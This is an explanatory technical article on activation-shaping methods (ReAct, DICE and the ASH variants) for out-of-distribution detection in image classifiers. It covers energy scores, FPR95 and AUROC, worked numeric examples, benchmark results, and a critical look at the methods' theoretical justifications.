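# Activation shaping for out-of-distribution detection, and whether its scores can be read as likelihoods

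## Out-of-distribution detection with a trained classifier

Activation shaping is a family of techniques for detecting when an image classifier has received an input unlike anything it was trained to recognise. At test time, these techniques clip, remove or rescale some of the numbers the trained network computes internally, then compute a score from the result. A high score marks the input as familiar, and a low score marks it as unfamiliar. The literature repeatedly addresses why such a crude intervention works, when it does, and whether the score is a likelihood, meaning an estimate of how probable the input is under the distribution that supplied the training images.

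Familiar inputs are called in-distribution (ID) and unfamiliar ones out-of-distribution (OOD). In image classification, the distinction usually depends on class, so a picture of an apple is OOD for a network trained only on vehicles and animals. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, apply this strictly and count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, note that a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a network trained on dogs. This definition depends on class rather than probability, so a badly blurred dog is ID even though such images may be very rare in the training data.

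### From image to logits

The classifiers in question have two parts. A feature extractor, which contains nearly all of the network, turns an image x into a vector a of D numbers, the activations of the second-to-last (penultimate) layer. A linear layer then turns a into K numbers, one per class:

z = Wa + b

Here W is a matrix with K rows and D columns, and b is a vector of K constants. The entries of z are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, D is 2,048, and K is 1,000 when the network is trained on the ImageNet-1k classes. The network's activations are never negative because they come after a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

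The step from a to z loses information. A matrix that maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which a can vary without changing any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that no detector that uses only the logits, or probabilities computed from them, can detect variation in those directions, however unusual it is.

Activation shaping acts just before this step. It replaces a with an altered vector, passes that vector through the same W and b, and computes a score from the new logits. The first method in this line, *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), clips the largest activations. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which removes the smallest activations. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen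 and colleagues, 2023) analyzes ASH and uses the analysis to derive SCALE, which multiplies all activations by one factor computed from the input.

All three methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without changing its weights. Other approaches change the training itself, for instance with extra network branches or heavier data augmentation, which requires more computation. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) also distinguish methods that define a score from methods that enhance an existing one. Shaping is an enhancement method, so it always needs a score to work with. It also need not affect classification. Sun and colleagues note that a system can use the shaped activations to decide whether an input is familiar and the original activations to classify it.

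### Why softmax confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier already produces something that looks like a measure of familiarity. The softmax function turns the logits into K positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest softmax probability is the network's confidence in its prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using this maximum softmax probability as an OOD score, and later work still uses it as a baseline. They also showed that the score can be misleadingly high, since a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

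This is partly because the formula makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The exponential function also magnifies small differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 4 higher than another's gets about 55 times the probability. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce high confidence if it resembles one class only somewhat more than the others.

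*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that there is also a geometric reason. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays in a single region, where every logit is a straight-line function of α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between the leading logit and the rest grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part within a region, a condition that ordinary training hardly ever violates. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly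 to images, because pixel values have a maximum and α cannot grow forever. But it does show that softmax confidence does not automatically fall with distance from the training data.

### The energy score

Most work on activation shaping uses a different score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced. It is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

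S(x) = log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

The name comes from physics-inspired models that assign low energy to observed data. The energy is −S, so a high S means low energy and a familiar input. The original formula has a temperature parameter, set here to 1.

Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (5, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 148.41, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 152.13. One score is the logarithm of this sum, 5.02. Another is the softmax confidence, 148.41 / 152.13, or 97.6%.

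| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score S |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 97.6% | 5.02 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 97.6% | 1.02 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 49.8% | 5.70 |

Lowering every logit by 4 does not change the confidence but lowers the energy score S by 4, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but S also depends on their level. In the last row, two classes tie. The confidence drops by half, which is appropriate for judging which class the image belongs to, but S rises slightly, because strong evidence for either of two known classes is still evidence that the image is familiar. S lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, so with a thousand classes it exceeds the largest logit by at most 6.9.

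Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy score S. Both terms tend to be large for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. Their example uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 test image received a confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while a photograph of a house number received 0.99 and 7.11. A single pair is little evidence about averages, but it shows that inputs with nearly the same softmax confidence can have clearly different energy scores.

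The energy score does not solve the problem that Hein and colleagues identified. S is never smaller than the largest logit, so it grows without limit along any ray on which that logit does. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, and their argument introduced likelihoods to the subject.

### From a score to a detector

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold τ. It accepts an input x as ID if S(x) is above τ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Researchers usually choose τ so that 95% of held-out ID images are accepted, which requires no OOD examples.

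Only the ranking of inputs matters for detection. Wang and colleagues observe that applying a strictly increasing function to a score does not change its evaluation. A detector that used the plain sum of exponentials, without the logarithm, would accept and reject the same images once its threshold was adjusted to match. The detector depends only on the score's level sets, meaning the groups of inputs that share a score, and on their order. A score could therefore produce the same detector as the true density of the training distribution without equalling that density anywhere.

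Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. The literature relies instead on FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

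Suppose a test contains twenty ID images. One scores 3.2, one scores 4.0, eight score between 5 and 6, and ten score above 7. Five OOD images score 2.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5. The threshold must be just below 4.0 to accept nineteen of the twenty ID images. Two of the five OOD images score above it, so the FPR95 is 40%. The AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The numbers of ID images that score higher than each OOD image are 20, 20, 19, 18 and 10, which add up to 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 87%.

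FPR95 is less stable than AUROC because it depends on the few ID images near the threshold. If the ID image at 4.0 had scored 4.6, FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have changed by one point, to 88%.

FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ on which class is positive. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as Djurisic and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, catching 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five, which requires a threshold above 6.5. Ten of the twenty ID images fall below that threshold, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

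### The standard test sets

Most experiments start from a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1k. The two CIFAR datasets each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet-1k has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The OOD images come from other datasets. For ImageNet, the older choice is the four datasets that Huang and Li (2021) assembled in *MOS*. The newer choice is the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which separates near-OOD datasets, whose images closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD datasets, whose images clearly differ from them.

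| ID set | Suite | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Older six-set suite | SVHN, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize, iSUN, Places365, Textures |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | OpenOOD v1.5 | Near: the other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet. Far: MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k | Older four-set suite | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |
| ImageNet-1k | OpenOOD v1.5 | Near: SSB-hard, NINCO. Far: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

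In the four-set suite, iNaturalist has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, SUN and Places each have about 10,000 pictures of scenes, and Textures has 5,640 images of surface patterns. SSB-hard comes from *Open-Set Recognition* by Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), who chose classes from the full ImageNet database for being close in meaning to the training classes. The OpenOOD version has 49,000 images in 980 classes. NINCO, from Bitterwolf and colleagues, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and OpenImage-O, from Wang and colleagues, has 17,632 images that annotators selected one by one.

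"Near" has somewhat different meanings in the CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because of how the sets were sorted.

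OpenOOD also reserves separate images for choosing a method's settings, such as how many activations to remove. Several earlier studies chose these settings using the test images, which makes the method's results look better than they should.

A more serious problem is that many supposedly OOD images are not OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets for OOD detection. They found objects from the training classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist. They built NINCO to avoid this problem, checking every image by eye. If the Places sample is representative, an ideal detector that accepted 95% of all images showing a training class and rejected everything else would record an FPR95 of about 57% on Places (0.95 × 59.5%). A method that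 reports a much lower figure there is rejecting many images that do show a training class, and the benchmark counts those rejections as correct.

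## How ReAct clips large activations

Sun and colleagues developed ReAct after finding an irregularity in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They plotted the mean and spread of each of the layer's 2,048 activations for ImageNet images and for plant photographs from iNaturalist. The mean was almost the same for every unit on ImageNet images, but on the plant photographs it varied sharply between units, and a few units averaged far above the rest. Plots for other OOD sets and for random noise resembled those for the plants.

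Part of this contrast may come from what is being averaged. An average over a thousand ImageNet classes smooths out units that respond strongly to only a few of them, which an average over 110 plant species does not do. An average over a narrow selection of ImageNet classes might therefore look uneven too. Detection improves when ReAct limits large activations, which is better evidence that they hurt detection.

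### The rule and its effect on the score

ReAct replaces every activation a_j with min(a_j, c), so values above the limit c become c and the rest stay the same. The limit is the same for every unit and every image. Sun and colleagues set it to a percentile of the activations on ID images, by default the 90th, which gives c = 1.00 for this ResNet-50. A tenth of ID activations exceed that limit, about 205 of the 2,048 in an average image, so clipping changes ID images' activations too, and it helps detection only if it reduces activations more on OOD images.

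Clipping removes max(a_j − c, 0) from each activation, which is the part above the limit. Because the last layer is linear, the logit of class k falls by

Σ_j W_kj · max(a_j − c, 0)

Clipping a unit lowers the logit of each class for which the unit has a positive weight and raises the logit of each class for which its weight is negative. The resulting change in the energy score S lies between the smallest and largest of these logit changes, and it depends most on the class with the largest logit.

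Suppose a toy network has four activations, two classes and no constants b. The weights are (2, 2, 1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0, 1, 2) for class 2. A familiar image activates the two units with the largest weights for class 1, while an unfamiliar image produces one large activation, in the fourth unit. ReAct clips activations at c = 1.

| Image | Activations | Logits | S | Clipped activations | New logits | New S |
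|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1.2, 1.1, 0.3, 0.2) | (4.9, 0.7) | 4.91 | (1, 1, 0.3, 0.2) | (4.3, 0.7) | 4.33 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 2.5) | (0.8, 5.2) | 5.21 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 1) | (0.8, 2.2) | 2.42 |

Without clipping, the unfamiliar image has the higher score. Clipping lowers the familiar image's score by 0.6 points and the unfamiliar image's by 2.8, which reverses the order. Clipping lowers a score much more when the score comes from one very active unit than when it comes from several moderately active ones.

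### What clipping gained and what it cost

On the older four-set ImageNet suite, with the energy score used throughout, clipping cut the FPR95 from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist, from 59.26% to 24.20% on SUN, and from 64.92% to 33.85% on Places, but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on Textures. The average fell from 58.41% to 31.43%, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 56.48%. The Places result is harder to interpret because many images in that set show objects from the training classes.

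Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles and chose the one that worked best with random-noise images standing in for OOD data, so the OOD test sets played no part in the choice. Their results on the test sets show how much depends on it:

| Percentile | Limit c | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
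| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gives about half of the improvement in FPR95 and leaves accuracy intact. Clipping at the 65th percentile makes detection worse than no clipping. At the 10th percentile, nearly every activation equals the threshold c, and the network can hardly classify anything. The large activations therefore contain much of what the network has learned about an image, and ReAct depends on reducing them without making them all equal.

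Djurisic and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy from clipping at the 90th percentile, from 76.13% to 73.75%. Their clipped accuracy matches the table, but their unclipped accuracy is higher, so the drop is either 1.3 or 2.4 percentage points, depending on which unclipped figure is used. A system can avoid the drop by classifying with the original activations, but it must then compute the last layer twice.

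The benefit also depends on the score and the layer. With softmax confidence instead of the energy score, clipping reduced the average FPR95 only from 66.95% to 58.28%. That fits how the scores work, because softmax confidence, unlike the energy score, does not change when all the logits fall by the same amount. With the energy score, clipping after the third of ResNet-50's four blocks instead of at the penultimate layer raised the FPR95 to 63.87%, which is worse than not clipping at all. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the general-purpose features of earlier layers, which respond similarly to ID and OOD images.

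### The argument for clipping

Sun and colleagues support the method with a probabilistic model of the activations. For ID images, they assume that every activation follows a rectified Gaussian, a bell curve with centre μ and width σ whose negative values the ReLU has set to zero. For OOD images, they let the centre vary between units and assume that the centres are positively skewed, with a few far above the rest. Averaging over units gives a lopsided distribution, which they model as an epsilon-skew-normal, again with negative values set to zero. This curve consists of two half bell curves joined at μ, with width (1 + ε)σ on the left and (1 − ε)σ on the right. It is symmetric when ε is 0 and has a long right tail when ε is negative.

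The expected loss from clipping is the average amount by which an activation exceeds c. For a limit above μ, the model gives

E[a − min(a, c)] = (1 − ε)² σ φ(t) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), with t = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values that Sun and colleagues use for their own plot. With σ = 0.5 and no skew, clipping lowers the average activation by 0.042. A skew of ε = −0.4 raises the loss to 0.137. Doubling σ to 1 without any skew raises it to 0.198, and both changes together raise it to 0.481. OOD activations are both more skewed and more spread out, so they lose more.

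If clipping lowers each activation by δ more on OOD images than on ID images, the logit of class k drops by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights. This is a larger drop for OOD images only if the sum is positive. Sun and colleagues assume that it is, and argue that this loses no generality because adding the same constant to every entry of W makes the sums positive without changing the class probabilities. However, adding a constant m to every weight raises every logit, and therefore the energy score S, by m times the sum of the activations, so the altered network is a different detector. Sun and colleagues note that their experiments did not require positive sums, and that clipping also helped when they added the constant.

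The derivation has a larger gap even if the weight sums are positive. It shows that clipping moves the scores in the right direction, but not that they end up separated. The model uses the same μ for ID and OOD activations, so the longer right tail makes the average OOD activation larger. With σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, the averages are 0.54 for ID and 0.82 for OOD before clipping, and 0.50 and 0.69 after. Every logit would then be higher on average for OOD images, with or without clipping. In real networks, however, ID images outscored OOD images in about 86% of pairs before any clipping. This is presumably because the units that ID images activate match the weights of their own class, which the model leaves out.

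Sun and colleagues observed the skew on four OOD sets but did not derive it. They suggest batch normalisation as a likely cause, because it rescales each unit with a mean and variance stored from the training data, and these may be badly wrong for unfamiliar images. When they recomputed these values on a batch of OOD images, the spikes disappeared and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct and 89.95% for the plain energy score. No working detector could do this, because it requires knowing in advance which images are OOD, and that knowledge may account for some of the improvement. Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause, because networks trained with two other kinds of normalisation showed the same skew. Clipping reduced average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with one kind and from 50.34% to 26.80% with the other.

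### DICE: removing weights instead

A logit is a sum of products W_kj · a_j, so setting a weight to zero can also remove a misleading contribution. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) averages each product over the training data, which gives a K-by-D matrix of contributions. It ranks all the entries together, keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the others to zero. On ImageNet it drops 70% of the weights. The selection is fixed before testing, and the energy score uses the same reduced weight matrix for every image.

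Sun and Li base their explanation on the variance of the scores rather than their average. If the products summed in a logit vary independently, the logit's variance is the sum of their variances, so leaving out a product reduces the logit's variance by the variance of that product. The energy score stays close to the largest logit, so its variance tends to fall too. A detector mistakes OOD images for in-distribution ones when their scores lie above the threshold, and a narrower distribution centred below the threshold has fewer such scores. Real products are not fully independent, but Sun and Li found that most covariances were near zero in a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, and that the rest made the reduction larger.

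But lower variance is not enough, because removing any set of independent products lowers it. When Sun and Li dropped 70% of the ImageNet weights at random, the average FPR95 rose from 58.41% to 76.28%, whereas dropping the same share by contribution lowered it to 34.75%. The selection must also preserve the distance between typical ID and OOD scores. On CIFAR-100, the average largest logit was 6.67 higher for ID than for OOD images with all weights in place, and 7.28 to 8.04 higher at the five levels of removal they measured.

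Removing the lowest-ranked tenth of the weights produces most of the ImageNet gain, reducing the FPR95 to 40.25%. Because activations are never negative, the lowest-ranked weights are negative weights on units that are often active, and they count as evidence against a class. Standard pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, keeps many of these, and its FPR95 was still 52.81% with 70% of the weights removed.

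DICE did better than ReAct on Textures, with an FPR95 of 31.72% against 47.30%, but worse on the other three ImageNet test sets. Applying both reduced the average FPR95 to 27.25%. DICE also lowered accuracy by a similar amount, from 75.20% to 73.82%, when the classifier also used the reduced weights. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet-101 network, Sun and Li report an FPR95 of 68.45% for the plain energy score, 62.27% for ReAct and 49.72% for DICE. Djurisic and colleagues could not reproduce the ReAct figure. In their run, clipping slightly worsened the FPR95, from 68.29% to 69.94%.

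ReAct improves detection by capping the largest activations, on the grounds that they distort the score. The next method, ASH, keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Djurisic and colleagues still got better average detection from their best versions of ASH than from ReAct on the same ResNet-50 and the same four test sets.

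## How ASH removes small activations

ASH works on one image at a time and needs no statistics from the training data. Its only setting is the pruning percentile p, the share of an image's activations that it removes. Djurisic and colleagues define three versions, which differ only in what they do with the activations that remain. The steps are:

1. Find t, the p-th percentile of the image's own activations.
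2. Add up all the activations to get s1.
3. Set every activation below t to zero.
4. Count the survivors, n, and add them up to get s2.
5. Leave the survivors unchanged (ASH-P, for pruning), replace each one with s1/n (ASH-B, for binary), or multiply each one by exp(s1/s2) (ASH-S, for scaling).

The final linear layer then computes logits from the shaped vector as usual, and the energy score is computed from those logits. In the code that Djurisic and colleagues released, ASH is a single line added between the final pooling step and this layer.

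ASH keeps the same number of activations for every image, so its cut-off t varies from image to image. At p = 90, a ResNet-50 keeps about 205 of its 2,048 activations, although different images keep different ones. ReAct instead uses the same limit c for every image, so the number of activations it changes varies.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has ten activations, (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0), and p is 80. The 80th percentile lies between 3 and 4, so ASH keeps only the two 4s. All ten activations add up to s1 = 20 and the two it keeps add up to s2 = 8, so the scaling ratio r = s1/s2 is 2.5.

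ASH-P keeps the two 4s. ASH-B replaces each of them with 20/2 = 10. ASH-S multiplies each by exp(2.5), or about 12.18, which gives 48.7.

The two 10s that ASH-B produces add up to 20, the total before pruning. This is true for any image, because n survivors with the value s1/n add up to s1. ASH-B therefore keeps the total activation and divides it equally among the survivors. Guglielmo and Masana write ASH-B with the mean of the survivors instead, which would give two 4s in this example and lose the removed activation. The original algorithm uses the sum before pruning, and so does the code in pytorch-ood, a software library of OOD detectors (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.ash*).

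The three versions treat concentrated activations differently, as a second image shows. Its activations, (8, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), also add up to 20, but the two that are kept account for 16 of that, so r is only 1.25 and exp(r) is 3.49.

| Version | Each survivor in the first image | Each survivor in the second image |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | 4 | 8 |
| ASH-B | 10 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 48.7 | 27.9 |

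ASH-P gives the larger values to the image with concentrated activations, ASH-B gives both images the same values, and ASH-S gives the larger values to the image whose activations are more spread out. This is a general property of the formulas. Let u = s2/s1 be the survivors' share of the total. After shaping, the survivors add up to

- u · s1 under ASH-P,
- s1 under ASH-B,
- u · exp(1/u) · s1 under ASH-S.

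For a fixed s1, the first total rises with u and the second does not change. The third falls, because the derivative of u · exp(1/u) is exp(1/u) · (1 − 1/u), which is negative when u is below 1. So ASH-S favours images with a high total activation spread over many units. This helps detection only if ID images have these properties more often than OOD images do.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

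Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on the older ImageNet suite of four OOD sets, using the same ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct. The table gives the FPR95 on each set and the averages over all four.

| Method | p | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | – | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% | 86.17% |
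| ASH-P | 60 | 44.57% | 52.88% | 61.79% | 42.06% | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| ASH-B | 65 | 14.21% | 22.08% | 33.45% | 21.17% | 22.73% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S | 90 | 11.49% | 27.98% | 39.78% | 11.93% | 22.80% | 95.12% |

Pruning alone lowers the average FPR95 by 8 points. The two versions that also change the survivors lower it by almost 36.

ReAct averaged 31.43% on the same test, and about three quarters of ASH-B's lead over it comes from Textures, the set on which clipping had helped least. On SUN and Places, ASH-B is only slightly better than ReAct, and ASH-S is worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many Textures images are mislabelled and actually show a training class. An ideal detector would accept these images, which would give it an FPR95 of about 24% on Textures. ASH-B and ASH-S both score below that, so they must be rejecting many of them.

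Djurisic and colleagues describe the values of p in the table as performing best, and they don't mention using separate images to choose them. The choice matters little on this network. For ASH-S, the average FPR95 stays below 25% at every tabulated value from 85 to 94. For ASH-B, a p of 70 would have given 22.39%, slightly better than the published figure.

The choice matters much more on other networks. With DenseNet-121, ASH-B has an average FPR95 of 47.08% at p = 65, barely better than the 50.40% without shaping, but 30.38% at p = 90. With VGG-16, an older network, ASH-B at p = 65 lowers the FPR95 from 54.33% to 32.20%, while ASH-S at p = 90 lowers it only to 52.09%. With MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, ASH-B lowers the FPR95 from 62.39% to 35.66%, but DICE and ReAct together lower it to 31.64%.

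For CIFAR, Djurisic and colleagues used DenseNet-101 networks with 342 activations in the penultimate layer, and averaged over the older six OOD sets.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 26.55% | 68.45% | 94.57% | 81.19% |
| ASH-P | 23.45% | 64.53% | 95.22% | 82.71% |
| ASH-B | 20.23% | 48.73% | 96.02% | 88.04% |
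| ASH-S | 15.05% | 41.40% | 96.61% | 90.02% |

The order of the three versions is clearer on CIFAR than on ImageNet. The best values of p are again high. For CIFAR-10, ASH-B and ASH-S use p = 95, which leaves 17 activations. Shaping hurts on one set, Places365, although the averages don't show this. On that set, ASH-S raises the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 from 39.40% to 48.45% and lowers the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 77.72% to 71.62%.

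ASH can also be combined with other scores and methods. On ImageNet, ASH-B reduced the FPR95 of softmax confidence from 64.76% to 37.86%, but on CIFAR-10 pruning barely changed it. Adding ASH-S to ReAct lowered ReAct's FPR95 on ImageNet from 31.43% to 24.88%. This is still slightly worse than ASH-S without ReAct, so adding ReAct's clipping to ASH-S doesn't help.

### The redundancy conjecture

ASH discards most of what a network has computed about an image. Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that this helps because modern networks represent their inputs in more detail than classification requires. These networks have far more parameters than the task needs, which makes training easier but also produces redundant features. They suggest that these features may help a network adapt to other tasks while making it worse at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. On this view, pruning removes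 the redundant features and so acts as regularisation applied after training instead of during it.

The main evidence in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* is that a classifier can remain accurate after heavy pruning. A ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of ImageNet validation images correctly without pruning, 76.01% with 65% of each image's activations removed, and 74.98% with 90% removed. Even with 99% removed, which leaves about 20 activations to distinguish a thousand classes, it classifies 64.98% correctly.

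These figures apply to both ASH-P and ASH-S. Multiplying all the surviving activations by the same positive number multiplies their contributions to every logit by that number, so the predicted class stays the same. (The constants b are not multiplied, but this made no difference to the measured accuracy.) The paper incorrectly attributes the equal accuracy to the softmax output being unaffected. The softmax probabilities do change, usually becoming more extreme, but their order stays the same.

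ASH-B's accuracy, by contrast, is 74.12% at p = 65 and is highest when p is between 80 and 90. With no pruning, ASH-B gives every unit the image's average activation. The shaped vectors then differ between images only in size, and the classifier fails completely. Apart from an image's total activation, ASH-B retains only which units are among the most active, and this is evidently enough to identify the class in most cases.

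ASH-RAND, an even cruder version, prunes in the same way and then replaces each remaining activation with a random number between 0 and 10. Accuracy is still 72.16% at p = 65 and 73.57% at p = 80. This confirms that most of the exact activation values are redundant for classification once the most active units are known.

This redundancy is narrower than the conjecture may suggest. ASH chooses which activations to keep separately for each image, and a unit it removes for one image may be among the strongest for the next, so the results do not imply that a network could do without 90% of its units. We would also expect the smallest activations to be more dispensable than a random selection, because a small activation contributes little to a logit unless its weight is large.

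Djurisic and colleagues also describe ASH-P as a ReLU whose cut-off depends on the input. If ASH-P comes just before a ReLU and the cut-off t is positive, the two together keep values above t and set the rest to zero. They take this as a reason to study activation functions that adapt to each input at test time. The description is accurate, but it does not explain why a higher cut-off should separate ID from OOD images, and it covers only the weakest of the three versions.

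### The same survivors with different values

If removing redundant activations were the main cause of the improvement, the values given to the remaining activations should matter much less than the pruning itself. Djurisic and colleagues provide a good test of this in their ablations, although they report the relevant figures in separate places. They tried four ways of setting the remaining activations' values in the ResNet-50 at p = 90, and all four keep the same units.

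| Value of each survivor | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random number between 0 and 10 (ASH-RAND) | 59.35% | 87.88% |
| Original value × s1/s2 | 36.72% | 92.31% |
| s1/n (ASH-B) | 27.58% | 94.24% |
| Original value × exp(s1/s2) (ASH-S) | 22.80% | 95.12% |

The pruning is the same in every row, but the FPR95 ranges from slightly worse than the 58.41% without shaping to less than half that figure.

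The second and fourth rows differ only in the number by which ASH multiplies the remaining activations. Changing it from s1/s2 to exp(s1/s2) improves the FPR95 by 14 points. The exponential makes this factor vary more between images. For example, ratios of 2.2 and 2.5 differ by 14%, while their exponentials differ by 35%. Multiplying by s1/s2 also restores the total activation to s1, however concentrated the activations are. The exponential instead lowers the total for images with concentrated activations relative to other images.

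The rules in the second and third rows keep the same units and restore the total to s1. They differ only in that ASH-B makes the surviving activations equal, which lowers the FPR95 by 9 points. Neither redundancy nor scaling directly explains this improvement, but it fits the reasoning behind ReAct, because under ASH-B a unit with an extremely large activation has no more influence than any other surviving unit.

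ASH-RAND discards the image's total activation as well as the individual values. It does better when it keeps more units, with an FPR95 of 45.37% and an AUROC of 90.80% at p = 65. So knowing which units are most active gives some information about whether an image is familiar, even without knowing how active they are. Djurisic and colleagues say that ASH-RAND consistently beats the unshaped energy score, which is true of its AUROC but not of its FPR95 at p = 90. The published detection figures for p = 70 and p = 75 are identical to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

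ASH-RAND is an imperfect test of what the selection of units contributes on its own, because its random values add noise. Setting the survivors to one constant for all images would be a better test, but the published ablations do not include it. The closest substitute is the method of Guglielmo and Masana, which replaces an image's largest activation with the average largest activation of ID images, and does the same for every other rank. Every image then has the same total and the same ratio r, so images differ only in the order of their units. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and the newer OpenOOD test sets, this method lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 50.46% to 40.92%, while ASH-S reached 35.05%. The order of the units therefore produces a substantial improvement even when images do not differ in scale. The comparison with ASH-S is less direct, since Guglielmo and Masana's method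 prunes nothing.

### Thresholds shared by all images

ASH computes a separate cut-off for each image, but it could instead use one cut-off for all images, computed from the activations on the training data. At p = 90, both approaches remove about 90% of all the activations on training images. If small activations were just clutter, a shared cut-off should remove them about as well as separate ones.

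A single cut-off shared by all images generally works less well than a separate cut-off for each image. For ASH-S at p = 90, the average FPR95 is 22.80% with separate cut-offs and 54.74% with a shared one. At p = 70, the shared cut-off gives 64.68%, which is worse than no shaping. For ASH-B at p = 90, the average is 27.58% with separate cut-offs and 48.25% with a shared one. Djurisic and colleagues conclude that separate cut-offs always work better, but in their tables ASH-B at p = 99 does better with a shared cut-off (41.70%) than with separate ones (45.43%).

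The formula for ASH-S suggests a reason for the difference. If one image has the activations from the first example and a weaker image has activations half as large, separate cut-offs keep the two largest activations in each image, and r = 2.5 for both. After shaping, the remaining activations add up to 97.5 in the first image and 48.7 in the second, so the stronger image's total is still twice as large.

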